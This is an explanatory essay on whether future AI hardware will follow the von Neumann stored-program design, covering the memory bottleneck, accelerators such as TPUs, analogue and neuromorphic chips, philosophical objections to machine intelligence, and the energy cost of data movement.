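# Will Future Computers Be von Neumann Machines? Predicting Machine Architectures and What It Means for AI Forecasts

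## What a von Neumann machine is and which machines depart from it

A von Neumann machine is a computer whose processor fetches instructions and data, one step after another, from a separate memory that holds both. It is named after the mathematician John von Neumann, who described the design in 1945. The University of Vermont course page *Stored program paradigm* calls this design the model behind virtually all modern general-purpose computers.

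Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) start from how much computation a dollar will buy. A performance forecast predicts what machines will be able to do, or at what cost, while a design forecast predicts which kind of machine will do it. Some forecasters decline to make design forecasts. They do not assume that intelligent machines will be von Neumann machines, and they think design is harder to predict than performance. Whether they are right depends partly on evidence and partly on what "von Neumann machine" means. The term can be defined narrowly enough to exclude an ordinary laptop or broadly enough to include nearly every digital computer on sale.

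### The 1945 design

The EDVAC was a planned successor to ENIAC, an electronic calculator at the University of Pennsylvania that operators set up for each new problem by plugging in cables and turning switches. The EDVAC would need no rewiring. Von Neumann's *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* (1945) describes a central arithmetic unit to calculate, a central control unit to direct the order of operations, a memory, an input, an output, and an outside recording medium for long-term storage. Engineers now call the arithmetic and control units together the processor, or CPU. The name "von Neumann machine" is contentious because the draft did not credit the others who worked on the design.

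A von Neumann machine stores instructions in memory as numbers, just as it stores data, so an operator can give it a new task by loading new numbers. A program can also alter its own instructions. According to the encyclopedia article *Von Neumann model*, early programs did this to work through a list, increasing the address inside an instruction each time they moved to the next item. Later processors had special registers for this job, and the practice faded.

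### One addition, step by step

Suppose the memory is a row of numbered cells, each holding one "word", a fixed-length group of digits. The control unit has a counter that holds the address of the next instruction, and the arithmetic unit has one register, the accumulator, that holds the number it is working on. A program in cells 1 to 3 adds the numbers in cells 100 and 101 and puts the sum in cell 102.

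1. The control unit sends address 1 to the memory and gets back the instruction "load from 100". It sends address 100, and the first number arrives in the accumulator. The counter moves to 2.
2. The control unit sends address 2 and gets back "add from 101". It sends address 101, the second number arrives, and the arithmetic unit adds it to the first. The counter moves to 3.
3. The control unit sends address 3 and gets back "store in 102". It sends address 102 and the sum.

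This is the fetch-execute cycle. One addition took six memory accesses: three to fetch instructions, two to fetch the numbers and one to store the result. Each access also required sending an address.

Real programs repeat such steps enormous numbers of times. A common example is the inner product, in which the machine multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds up the products. On each pass, the only new data are one number from each list. The rest of the traffic on the path is instructions, the running total if it is kept in memory, and the index that tracks the program's place in the lists. The example matters for AI because, as Jouppi, Young and colleagues explain in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017), an artificial neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a simple nonlinear function. The weighted sum is the inner product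 of the inputs and the neuron's weights.

### The bottleneck and the Harvard variant

In his *1977 ACM Turing Award Lecture*, John Backus, who had led the IBM group that created the programming language Fortran, described the von Neumann machine as a processor, a memory and a tube between them that carries one word at a time. He called the tube the von Neumann bottleneck, which became the usual name for the path between processor and memory. A program has to make large changes to the memory by sending single words back and forth through the tube.

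Backus added that much of the traffic through the tube is not useful data. The processor needs a word's address before the word can travel. That address either comes through the tube, which requires another address, or is calculated using instructions that came through the tube. Backus also complained that the tube had become an intellectual bottleneck, because programmers had learned from it to think one word at a time. The lecture proposed a style of programming that combines whole functions, and new machines to suit it.

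John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, doubted that the programming style would help with the hardware. In *Random Remarks on "Can programming be liberated from the von Neumann style?"* (1978), he wrote that parallelism solves the bottleneck, and that programmers can have parallelism in either functional or sequential notation. Modern graphics chips are a fair example of parallelism in sequential notation, since each of their many threads follows an ordinary sequential program.

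The Harvard design, an older way to ease the traffic, gives instructions and data separate memories and separate paths. In the addition above, the machine could fetch the second instruction while the first number was still on its way, and the six trips would fit into four time slots. Most current processors mix the two designs, with separate small, fast memories (caches) near the arithmetic unit for instructions and data, and one large memory shared by both.

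People use "bottleneck" for two different limits. Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, define a von Neumann architecture as a stored-program computer that cannot fetch an instruction and handle data at the same time, because both use one bus. The Harvard design removes that limit by giving instructions and data separate paths, but data still has to travel between memory and the processor, which is the limit Backus described. From here on, "von Neumann bottleneck" means Backus's limit, which the path between processor and memory sets on speed and energy.

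*von Neumann's missing "Second Draft"* (Végh, 2020) points out that von Neumann ignored signal travel time in his 1945 draft, and justified doing so only for vacuum tubes, where travel took roughly a thousandth as long as processing.

### Two senses of the term

In *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept*, the historians Haigh, Priestley and Rope call the confusion around "stored program" endemic and propose replacing the term with three narrower ideas. In slides on the paper, Haigh lists these as a way of writing code, an architecture and a set of hardware choices. All three appear in the 1945 draft, but later builders often adopted one without the others. A machine can therefore use von Neumann's kind of program without using his architecture.

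In the strict sense, a von Neumann machine has one processor that fetches instructions and data, step by step, from one separate memory over a shared path. People also use the term more broadly for any digital computer that stores its program in memory, where it can be replaced, however many processors the computer has. "Stored-program machine" is a clearer name for this broad sense.

The answer to whether future computers will be von Neumann machines depends on whether the term is used strictly or broadly. In the strict sense, computers began departing from the design long ago, when they acquired split caches and then multiple processors, so a forecast that future AI will run on something else comes close to describing the present. The same forecast is bold in the broad sense, because it means that people will stop running AI on programmable digital machines.

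Papers that skip this step classify the same chips differently. *Coupled oscillator networks for von Neumann and non von Neumann computing* (Bonnin, Traversa and Bonani, 2020) counts graphics chips as essentially sequential because the number of items they can handle at once, though large, does not grow with the size of the problem. This standard is so demanding that any chip with a fixed number of arithmetic units fails it, including Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). *Systolic Array Data Flows for Efficient Matrix Multiplication in Deep Neural Networks* (Raja, 2024) instead places the TPU outside the von Neumann family and graphics chips inside it.

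### Terms for the work and the chips

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, and a FLOP is an operation on floating-point numbers, the computer's version of scientific notation. Training is the process of computing a neural network's weights, and inference is using the trained network to produce answers. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Dennard scaling is the rule that smaller transistors need proportionally less voltage and current, so a chip can hold more of them and run them faster without giving off more heat per unit of area. This broke down in the mid-2000s. Clock speeds reached 3 to 4 billion cycles a second by the early 2000s and, as Katti and colleagues note, have not improved in nearly two decades.

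### A test in four parts

Four questions sort machines more finely than the name can:

- Is there a replaceable stored program, so that the same hardware can do a different task tomorrow?
- Is memory separate from arithmetic, so that data has to travel before anything can happen to it?
- Is there an instruction sequence, with a counter or something like it deciding what comes next?
- Is the machine digital, working with discrete symbols and not with continuous quantities such as voltages?

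The answer to all four questions is yes for a von Neumann machine in the strict sense, which also has only one processor and one path. For a stored-program machine, only the answers to the first and last questions must be yes.

A modern CPU has several cores, each running its own fetch-execute cycle. A graphics processing unit (GPU), originally built to draw images, has thousands of arithmetic units. One instruction directs a group of these units, each working on different data. The GPU therefore fetches one instruction for many calculations, but the data still comes from a separate memory.

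The first TPU, which Google put into its data centres in 2015, departs further from the von Neumann design. Its core is a systolic array, a grid of 256 by 256 cells that each hold one weight. On each clock cycle, a cell takes an input from the cell to its left and a running sum from the cell above. It multiplies the input by its weight, adds the product to the sum, then passes the new sum down and the input to the right. The sum that leaves the bottom of a column is a complete weighted sum of 256 products. Inputs enter each row slightly later than the row above, so the calculation crosses the grid as a diagonal wave. The chip reads each input from its buffer once and uses it in 256 multiplications.

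Each of the grid's 65,536 cells does a multiplication and an addition 700 million times a second, which gives the chip its peak of 92 trillion operations a second. One 12-byte instruction can send 200 rows of inputs through the grid, which comes to about 13 million multiplications and as many additions, whereas the earlier example needed three instructions for a single addition.

Raja's paper describes systolic arrays as free of the von Neumann bottleneck, which is roughly true inside the grid. But the TPU's weights still had to come from a separate memory chip, so the bottleneck moved to the connection between the TPU and that memory. Jouppi and colleagues found that four of the six applications they tested ran only as fast as the memory could supply weights, and estimated that the faster memory of a contemporary GPU would triple the speed the TPU achieved.

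A wafer-scale chip uses nearly all of a silicon disc that manufacturers would normally cut into many separate chips. It has a very large number of small cores, each beside its own memory. The cores still run stored instructions, but data travels a shorter distance between memory and core.

**Dataflow machines.** In a dataflow machine, an operation runs when its inputs arrive rather than when a counter reaches it. To work out (a + b) × (c − d), the machine can start the addition and subtraction together, then multiply once it has both results. Backus (1982), in *Function-level computing*, pointed to a project under Arvind at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and described a related machine by Gyula Mago of the University of North Carolina. Mago's design was a tree of up to a million cells. To divide every number in a list by the sum of their squares, the cells at the base would square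 their own numbers, the cells above would add the squares on the way up, and the total would travel back down for the base cells to divide by. The machine had no central store, but each cell was a tiny processor with its own tiny store, so even this design was built from something like von Neumann machines.

An **in-memory chip** does its arithmetic inside the array that holds the data. In the usual design, row and column wires cross, and a small device at each crossing stores a weight as its electrical conductance. When voltages are applied to the rows, each device passes a current equal to voltage times conductance, and each column wire adds up the currents that flow into it. This produces a weighted sum without fetching the weights. HERMES, an IBM research chip, works this way and uses converters at its edges to turn the currents into digital numbers.

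**Spiking neuromorphic chips** imitate nervous systems. Their artificial neurons keep their own state, sit close to their weights and send a pulse only when something happens. Intel's Loihi 2 and the commercially available SpiNNaker2 are digital, although many people assume that spiking chips are analogue. BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University, does have an analogue core.

**Optical and quantum machines.** An optical processor calculates with light. *Bridging the Band Gap* (Tye, Hofmann and Stanley-Marbell, 2021) examines one proposed network in which interference between light signals performs the multiplication and a detector reads the result, though electronics must still supply the weights. A quantum computer works on qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1. It applies a sequence of operations, called gates, to the qubits in place, while a conventional computer stores the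 list of gates and sends the control signals.

**Chips with fixed weights.** Tye and colleagues distinguish programmable hardware from fixed-function hardware, which processes data in one set way, as a video-decoding chip does. A chip with a model's weights built into its wiring is also fixed-function. It never fetches weights from memory, and running a new model requires a new chip.

| Machine | Replaceable stored program? | Memory separate from arithmetic? | Instruction sequence? | Digital? | Which sense fits |
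|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDVAC, as planned in 1945 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strict and broad |
| CPU with several cores | Yes | Yes, apart from caches | Yes, one or more per core | Yes | Broad; a single core comes close to strict |
| GPU | Yes | Yes, apart from caches | Yes, many at once | Yes | Broad |
| Systolic array (first TPU) | Yes, supplied by a host computer | Partly; weights sit in the cells during use | Yes, but few instructions | Yes | Broad, together with its host |
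| Wafer-scale chip | Yes | Mostly no; each core has its own | Yes, in each core | Yes | Broad |
| Dataflow machine | Yes, as a network of operations | Varies | No | Yes | Broad |
| In-memory chip | Weights, yes; program in the controller | No | Only in the controller | Often mixed | Neither, for an analogue array |
| Spiking neuromorphic chip | Yes, as network settings or code | Mostly no | Varies; not for the network as a whole | Some are, some are mixed | Broad for some digital designs |
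| Optical processor | Settings only | Usually | Not in the optical part | No | Neither |
| Quantum computer | Yes, in a conventional controller | No | Yes, a sequence of gates | No, though its final readings are | Neither |
| Chip with fixed weights | No, or only in minor parts | No, for the weights | Largely fixed | Usually | Neither |

Some of these entries are debatable, and the hardest to settle are those where only part of the system is unusual. The TPU is an accelerator, a chip that does a narrow class of calculations under the direction of a general-purpose processor. Google built it to plug into existing servers, and the host server sends it every instruction. The neural networks in the 2017 tests took between 100 and 1,500 lines of code each, inside applications that ran to thousands or millions of lines on the host. Most neuromorphic chips also depend on conventional machines, because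 users train the networks on GPUs or other conventional hardware and then copy the weights to the chip.

A data centre full of optical or in-memory accelerators would therefore still, as a whole, be a collection of stored-program machines. Someone who classifies whole systems could keep calling them von Neumann machines almost indefinitely, whatever changed inside the accelerators. For AI forecasts, it is more useful to classify the part that does most of the arithmetic, because that part largely determines how much computation a dollar buys.

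## Whether intelligence requires a different architecture

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon published *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. They worked at the Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An intelligence explosion is a rapid run of improvement that might begin once machines are better than people at designing machines. Near the start of the paper, Muehlhauser and Salamon list things they "will not assume", including that a classical von Neumann architecture can realise human-level intelligence, that intelligent machines will be conscious, and that Moore's law will continue.

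### What the disclaimer does

Some well-known critics of AI had argued against the idea that a conventional computer could think by following rules. Muehlhauser and Salamon reply that these objections do not apply to AI in general, because AI does not have to take that form. A reader who is sure that a von Neumann machine could never think can still accept their forecast if engineers could build another kind of machine that does.

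The disclaimer puzzled at least one reader, a newcomer to the subject who commented in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*, the forum thread where Muehlhauser invited feedback. The reader wrote that the opening disclaimers made the paper seem defensive, and admitted to not knowing what a classical von Neumann architecture was.

The disclaimer also reflects Muehlhauser and Salamon's practice of looking for outcomes that several different paths could bring about. They think people underestimate how likely such outcomes are. The chance that at least one path succeeds is at least as high as the chance that the most likely path does, and it can be much higher. Suppose there are three ways to build human-level AI, each with a 30% chance of working. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

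But the three may not be independent. If they all depend on the same missing insight into how learning works, they may succeed or fail together, and the total could be as low as 30%. Different computer architectures share chip factories and learning methods, so they are far from independent. The disclaimer therefore makes the forecast safer, but by less than one would expect from simply counting architectures.

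Muehlhauser and Salamon do not assume that human-level AI will run on a conventional architecture, but they do not predict a new one either. Their forecast would still hold if the first human-level AI ran on ordinary servers.

### Three claims about von Neumann machines

Doubts about von Neumann machines usually come down to one of three claims, which have very different consequences for a forecast:

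1. **Impossibility:** human-level intelligence cannot run on a von Neumann machine at all.
2. **Impracticality:** it can, but too slowly or expensively to matter.
3. **Cost advantage:** it can, at a useful speed and price, but another kind of machine would do it more cheaply.

If human-level AI is impossible on conventional computers, forecasters can't use the falling price of conventional computation to predict when it will arrive. If it is possible but impractical, it would be delayed until prices fall far enough or a better machine arrives. If another kind of machine could simply run it more cheaply, that would change the price of AI, and perhaps its date, but not whether it is possible.

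Muehlhauser and Salamon combine ability and efficiency by defining intelligence as the power to achieve goals across many domains, divided by the resources used. A slow machine that uses many resources therefore counts as less intelligent. One commenter on the draft noticed that, oddly, an AI could not become more intelligent by adding hardware if "resources" includes hardware. It is clearer to treat intelligence as ability and measure resource use separately.

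### What universality guarantees

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a universal machine, one that could read a description of any other computing machine and imitate it. Stored-program machines are universal up to the limits of their memory, so with enough memory and time, any digital architecture can calculate whatever another can. A von Neumann machine can imitate a dataflow machine by keeping a list of the operations whose inputs have arrived and running them one at a time. It can imitate a digital spiking chip by updating each artificial neuron in turn.

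A brain is not a digital computer, so extending this argument to brains also requires assuming that a computer can calculate the relevant physics of a brain precisely enough. Voltages in neurons vary continuously, and a digital computer can only approximate them. But neurons are noisy, and an error much smaller than the noise should make no difference to what a brain can do.

Universality is also a property of how parts are arranged rather than of the parts themselves. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) separates a physical technology, such as transistors, from a computational architecture, such as logic gates arranged into processors and memory. The paper argues that it would be a fallacy to conclude that any technology can run digital programs regardless of its arrangement. In a comment included in the paper, a reader defends the idea that the brain might be digital at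 a higher level, where messy neurons could together behave like a system that processes discrete symbols by rules, even though no single neuron is a logic gate.

Universality puts no useful limit on how long a simulation takes. Theorists usually assume that any two reasonable designs can simulate each other with at most a polynomial slowdown, so the number of steps may be squared or cubed, for example, but does not grow exponentially. Even squaring turns a task of one million steps into one of one trillion, which takes a machine that does a billion steps a second about 17 minutes instead of a thousandth of a second. For quantum computers even the polynomial limit is in doubt, since the best known methods for simulating them in general on conventional machines take exponentially longer as the number of qubits grows.

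The overhead could in principle be far smaller. Dewey argues in *Additively efficient universal computers* that some physically possible computers could simulate any other computer with a fixed amount of extra time and memory, regardless of the task's size. He builds on an earlier argument by the physicist David Deutsch. But the argument applies to the best universal machines that physics permits, and an ordinary server may not be one of them.

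A strict von Neumann machine is very slow at imitating anything that works in parallel, because it has only one processor. Estimates of the computation needed to match a brain vary enormously, but suppose it takes 10¹⁵ operations a second. A single processor doing 10⁹ operations a second would need a million seconds, or nearly 12 days, to reproduce one second of thought. Imitating a brain on such a machine would be possible but plainly impractical.

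### Penrose's argument from mathematics

The physicist Roger Penrose denies that a computer can calculate what matters in a brain. His argument, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Suppose a program F captures everything a mathematician can soundly prove. If F is consistent, Gödel's method constructs a statement that is true but that F cannot prove. The mathematician, knowing that F is sound, can see that the statement is true, so F does not capture everything the mathematician can prove. Penrose concludes that mathematical understanding is not computation, and suggests that it depends on undiscovered physics inside neurons.

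The doubtful step is the assumption that the mathematician knows F is sound. A program that captured everything a person could prove would be enormous, and the person might be unable to check it. Mathematicians also make mistakes, so they cannot assume that they are consistent. Consistent with Gödel's theorem, a mathematician could be running a program whose soundness they cannot establish.

Readers of *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2*, a forum post about the remaining obstacles to superintelligence, used physics to debate Penrose's argument. One reply maintained that known physics already describes the protons, neutrons, electrons and photons in a brain well enough for every biological purpose. If this is right, and a computer can solve the equations, Penrose's conclusion is false, regardless of where his argument goes wrong. Penrose would deny that known physics is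 enough.

If Penrose is right, his argument would rule out intelligence in GPUs, dataflow machines and digital neuromorphic chips as well as in von Neumann machines. Intelligence would require a machine that exploits new physics, so rearranging processors and memory would not help.

### Van Gelder and Port's argument from time

The philosopher Tim van Gelder and the linguist Robert Port argued in *It's About Time* (1995) that a mind is a system that changes continuously, in constant interaction with a body and its surroundings, and should not be described as a sequence of operations on symbols. Van Gelder's best-known illustration is the governor on a steam engine. Two weighted arms spin with the engine. As it speeds up, the arms swing outwards and close the steam valve, and as it slows, they drop and open it. An engineer could do the same job with a device that measures the speed, compares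 it with a target, calculates a correction and moves the valve. The spinning arms control the speed without separate steps or a stored number that stands for it.

This is a serious proposal about how brains work, and it may be right, but it does not rule out a digital machine doing the same job. Engineers routinely solve the equations of such systems in small time steps, and digital controllers now regulate most car engines. The controller must keep up with the engine. Van Gelder and Port's emphasis on time therefore amounts to a requirement that the machine be fast enough, and the dispute is again about whether a digital machine would be impractical.

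### Whether digital machines are too slow to matter

A footnote in the post on algorithmic overhang raises the possibility that the algorithms behind superintelligence may run badly on the von Neumann architecture. The post calls this plausible but unlikely, because universal computers can run any algorithm and already run neural networks, though not always efficiently. Universality implies that a von Neumann machine could run these algorithms, but it doesn't limit how long they would take, which could be a million years.

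The post's forecast is more useful. It gives a better than even chance that, once researchers discover how mammalian brains learn, a venture-backed startup could build a superintelligence on CPUs, GPUs or whatever other hardware was on sale, though specialised hardware would be far more efficient. These claims are consistent, since conventional hardware could be practical even if specialised hardware would cost less.

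What digital AI has already done is better evidence than either footnote or forecast. *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in late May 2026 an AI proved a result connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős by using a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply to it. Systems of this kind run on digital accelerators. Penrose chose original mathematics as his example of what computation could not do. The result does not show whether the AI understood its proof in Penrose's sense, but a forecast of capability does not depend on that.

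The same article gives a reason not to generalise too quickly from mathematics. It quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who pointed out that in a closed system such as mathematics, a machine can propose its own conjectures, test them and learn from the failures at little cost. A robot learning to look after a patient gets slower and more expensive feedback. Impracticality could still be true for abilities like this, although the obstacle may be a lack of data rather than the computer's design.

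Von Neumann machines in the strict sense, however, are impractical for modern AI. A single processor performing ten billion operations a second would take more than 30 million years to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations, roughly the scale of the largest language models of 2023. Modern AI is practical because thousands of chips, each with many arithmetic units, share the work. The results refute the claim that stored-program machines are impractical for AI, but a critic who meant only von Neumann machines in the strict sense was right.

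### The brain as evidence

The human brain is the one undisputed example of human-level intelligence, so we know that some arrangement of matter can produce it. We also know that it can run on little power. One commenter on Muehlhauser and Salamon's draft put the brain's power use at about 20 watts, compared with 12 watts for the commenter's own laptop when nearly idle.

Training a large AI model takes much more energy than running a brain. *Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) gives a figure of 1,287 megawatt-hours for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. A 20-watt brain would take about 7,300 years to use that much. The comparison is unfair because it leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain and the millions of people that one trained model can serve. Still, the gap is large enough to show that present AI uses far more energy than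 intelligence physically requires.

None of this shows that a machine must resemble a brain. The brain is one example of a design that is sufficient for intelligence, and we would have to survey the alternatives to show that its design is necessary. Evolution also worked under constraints that engineers do not share. It had to use living cells that grow from a single cell and run on food, and each new version had to be a small change to an animal that already worked. Some of the brain's complexity may have nothing to do with thinking. A commenter on the algorithmic overhang post suggested that part of it might protect against parasites.

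Ororbia, a computer scientist, and Friston, a neuroscientist, make the stronger argument that human-level AI may need hardware and software that are inseparable, as in an organism. They point to the energy used because of the von Neumann bottleneck, which is a physical reason to expect such a machine to be cheaper to run. They also argue from the philosophy of life that an organism's intelligence grows out of its effort to stay alive in a changing environment, so a system that cannot die lacks what makes intelligence develop. If this were true of all intelligence, it would support the claim that von Neumann machines cannot reach human-level intelligence. But digital systems have succeeded in mathematics without a body to keep alive, which is evidence against it.

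### Mortal computation

Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, introduced the phrase "mortal computation" in a 2022 paper on a learning method called the forward-forward algorithm. Kleiner (2024) explains in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* that Hinton described a machine that learns by exploiting the quirks of one particular piece of hardware, such as unplanned variations in its wiring. The learned settings are useless on any other device, so the knowledge dies with the hardware. An ordinary program is "immortal" because it can run on other machines.

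A machine that learns what to do, instead of following exact instructions, could use less energy and be easier to manufacture. A digital computer must behave exactly as its program specifies, and Hinton (2023) says in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that this takes high power and precise fabrication. In a machine that learns, the learning works around small defects in the parts, so the manufacturer could use very low-power analogue ones.

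Learning is the hard part for analogue devices. Most neural networks learn by backpropagation, in which a program measures the error in the output and works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed. That calculation needs an accurate description of what every layer did, which nobody has for an analogue device with unknown quirks. Hinton's forward-forward algorithm avoids the backward calculation by running the network forwards twice, once on real data and once on false data. Each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to the real data and weakly to the false data.

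Hinton presented the idea at NeurIPS in December 2022. According to VentureBeat (2022), he predicted a completely different type of computer, though not for a few years. He did not expect it to replace digital machines in jobs such as keeping bank accounts. His example was a one-dollar chip, running on a few watts, that would let people talk to their toasters. This forecast about computer design rests on lower cost, and Hinton did not say that digital machines could not be intelligent.

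Kleiner distinguishes two readings of mortal computation, which differ in how far it departs from ordinary computing. On the first, the device performs an ordinary computation whose details are unknown to outside observers. With enough time, an engineer could measure those details and simulate the device on a digital machine, so its mortality would be a practical limitation. On the second, the device does something no Turing machine can do, and only this reading could support the claim that such a simulation is impossible.

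Kleiner then argues that if consciousness is a computation, it must be a mortal one. Kleiner defines a computation as immortal if it is a combination of basic reference operations, such as a processor's instructions, and holds that anything able to perform the computation must also be able to perform those operations. A conscious animal that nobody could program cannot perform a processor's instructions, so whatever computation makes it conscious is not built from them and is therefore mortal.

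The argument's weak point is its rule about reference operations. A chip with fixed weights can calculate the same weighted sums as a GPU program, yet it cannot run the GPU's instructions. Either the two are not performing the same computation, in which case Kleiner's notion of computation distinguishes machines much more finely than their behaviour does, or the rule is false. Kleiner also leaves open whether immortal computations could realise a mortal one. Finally, the argument is about consciousness, which Muehlhauser and Salamon declined to assume.

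The practical objection is that learning methods for mortal hardware lag behind backpropagation. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) finds that many brain-inspired methods suit analogue chips but do not necessarily compete with backpropagation on digital ones. *PhyFF* adapts the forward-forward algorithm to train layers of different physical systems without a full description of their physics. It reports better results than other methods designed for such hardware, but this is a much easier standard than matching backpropagation on a large digital system.

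### Why Hinton changed his mind

By May 2023 Hinton had left Google and was warning about the power of digital AI. He told an interviewer that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people (Fortune, 2023). He had long thought computer models were less powerful than the brain (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*). In a later interview, he said he had always believed that making digital AI more like the brain would make it smarter, until he realised that digital systems had something much better (transcribed in CEOInterviews, *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*).

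Exact copies of a digital model can share what they learn. Hinton's 2023 abstract describes thousands of identical digital agents, each looking at a different set of data. Each agent computes how to change its weights to learn from its data. The agents then average their changes, and every copy applies the result, so each gains from data that only one of them saw. The method works because a given weight has the same effect in every copy. In two analogue devices with different quirks, the same change to the same weight could have different effects.

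Analogue devices can pass on what they have learned only by example. A newer device learns to imitate an older one's outputs, a process Hinton calls slow and painful. A written sentence carries perhaps a few hundred bits, while two copies of a digital model with 100 billion weights can exchange 100 billion numbers in one round of averaging. According to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, Hinton said in a June 2025 lecture that digital systems are millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information. He also thinks backpropagation scales much better than any method yet found for analogue hardware.

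Hinton still wrote in the 2023 abstract that analogue machines could use very little power, but he had changed his mind about which advantage matters more for acquiring knowledge. His earlier and later positions are compatible, because a digital system could do the learning and a cheap analogue chip in a toaster could then learn to imitate it.

Hinton's argument favours digital machines over analogue ones, but it gives no advantage to a single processor with a separate memory. GPUs, wafer-scale chips and digital spiking chips can all hold exact copies of the same weights. If Hinton is right, future AI will probably run on stored-program machines, though their designs could be nothing like the EDVAC's.

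The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom Lichtenberg quotes, replied to Hinton in 2026 that language models are interactive fiction trained to predict the language of real beings, and are not beings themselves. This objection concerns Hinton's claims about minds and does not affect the advantage of copying.

More than a decade before Hinton's argument, a commenter on Muehlhauser and Salamon's draft warned that copies that think alike will neglect the same lines of research. A billion Einsteins, for example, might all ignore quantum physics. The copies might also waste effort by following up the same references. Giving each copy different data, as Hinton describes, reduces this problem but does not remove it, because averaging keeps returning the copies to the same weights.

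The contrast between copyable digital machines and uncopyable analogue ones may also be less sharp than it seems. Much of the energy saving that Ororbia and Friston describe comes from calculating inside the memory, and a digital chip can do that and still let its weights be copied exactly. Engineers can also train weights on a digital machine and copy them onto several analogue in-memory chips. Each chip will have slightly different errors, so the copies are only approximate and may need individual correction.

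## What physics says about the cost of moving data

Digital machines already do much of what critics once thought only another kind of machine could do, so the best remaining argument for a new architecture is that it could use less energy. In present computers, moving a number usually takes far more energy than calculating with it.

### The energy of an operation and a memory read

The most commonly quoted energy figures come from Mark Horowitz's talk *Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)* (2014). They describe 45-nanometre chips, a generation that was already old at the time. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) still presents them as figures for a modern process. The table compares Horowitz's figures, as restated in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026), with figures for 7-nanometre chips from *The Rise of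 Low Precision Floating Point* (2026). A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips mounted beside the processor.

| Action | 45 nm figures | 7 nm figures |
|---|---|---|
| Add two 32-bit integers | 0.1 pJ | 0.03 pJ |
| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 pJ | 1.3 pJ |
| Read 64 bits from memory on the chip | 10–100 pJ, depending on its size | 7.5 pJ, for a small 8 KB memory |
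| Read 64 bits from HBM | – | 350 pJ |
| Read 64 bits from an ordinary memory chip | 1,300–2,600 pJ | 1,300 pJ |

The energy needed for arithmetic fell by about two-thirds between the two generations, while the energy needed for an ordinary memory read hardly fell. A read now takes about 1,000 times as much energy as a 32-bit multiplication.

AI accelerators mostly use HBM, which takes less energy to read. *RPU* (2026), a design for an inference chip, gives 3.44 pJ per bit for HBM3e, a type common in current accelerators. Only 0.18 pJ of that goes on opening the row of cells that holds the bit. Moving the bit takes another 0.2 pJ for each millimetre across the memory chip and about 0.15 pJ for each layer of the stack it passes through. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) uses 11.68 pJ per bit for Nvidia's H100 accelerator, more than three times as much, and 0.52 pJ for a 16-bit operation.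 Even at the lower figure for HBM, fetching a 16-bit weight takes about 50 times as much energy as multiplying by it and adding the product to a sum.

The energy needed to move data depends mostly on distance, because a chip sends a bit by charging or discharging a wire, and a longer wire holds more charge. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, gave typical energy figures in Communications of the ACM in 2022. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes 0.02 picojoules (pJ). Moving them one millimetre to the adder takes 1.9 pJ, and moving them 40 millimetres across a large chip takes 77 pJ. Reading 64 bits from a 256 MB memory on the chip takes 58 pJ, of which 57.4 pJ is used for communication.

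Even when the ratio is 1,000 to 1, a computer can spend less than 99.9% of its energy on moving data, because a good design uses each number many times after fetching it. The TPU's systolic array does this, and Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, credits it with cutting the energy overhead of each calculation more than tenfold. *Breaking the memory wall* (2025) attributes most of the energy use and delay in computing systems to traffic between memory and processor, and recommends computing inside the memory. But *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) measured up to 248 watts for the memory of Nvidia's H200 accelerator, about 35% of the chip's 700-watt budget. If a new design eliminated that memory's power use and changed nothing else, the chip would need about a third less power. Data movement's full share is larger, since the 248 watts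 exclude the wires inside the processor.

The gain from improving only the arithmetic is similarly limited. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System* (2016) puts memory's share of total system power at well over half, so more efficient arithmetic hardware with the same memory would improve energy efficiency less than twofold.

### The roofline model

Moving data also takes time. The roofline model gives a chip's maximum speed as the lower of two limits:

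speed = min(P, B × I)

P is the peak arithmetic rate in operations per second, B is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and I is the number of operations the program does for each byte it fetches. Memory bandwidth limits the program's speed when I is below P/B, and the peak arithmetic rate limits it when I is above P/B.

Language models generate text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. If a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, the chip does one multiplication and one addition per weight to produce one token for one user, or about 140 billion operations. It also has to fetch all 70 GB of weights, because they don't fit on the processor, so it does only two operations for each byte it fetches.

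At 8 terabytes per second, the transfer takes 8.75 milliseconds. At 4.5 quadrillion operations per second, the arithmetic takes about 0.03 milliseconds. Even if the two overlap perfectly, the chip can produce at most about 114 tokens per second. Its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time, so doubling their speed would not noticeably increase that rate.

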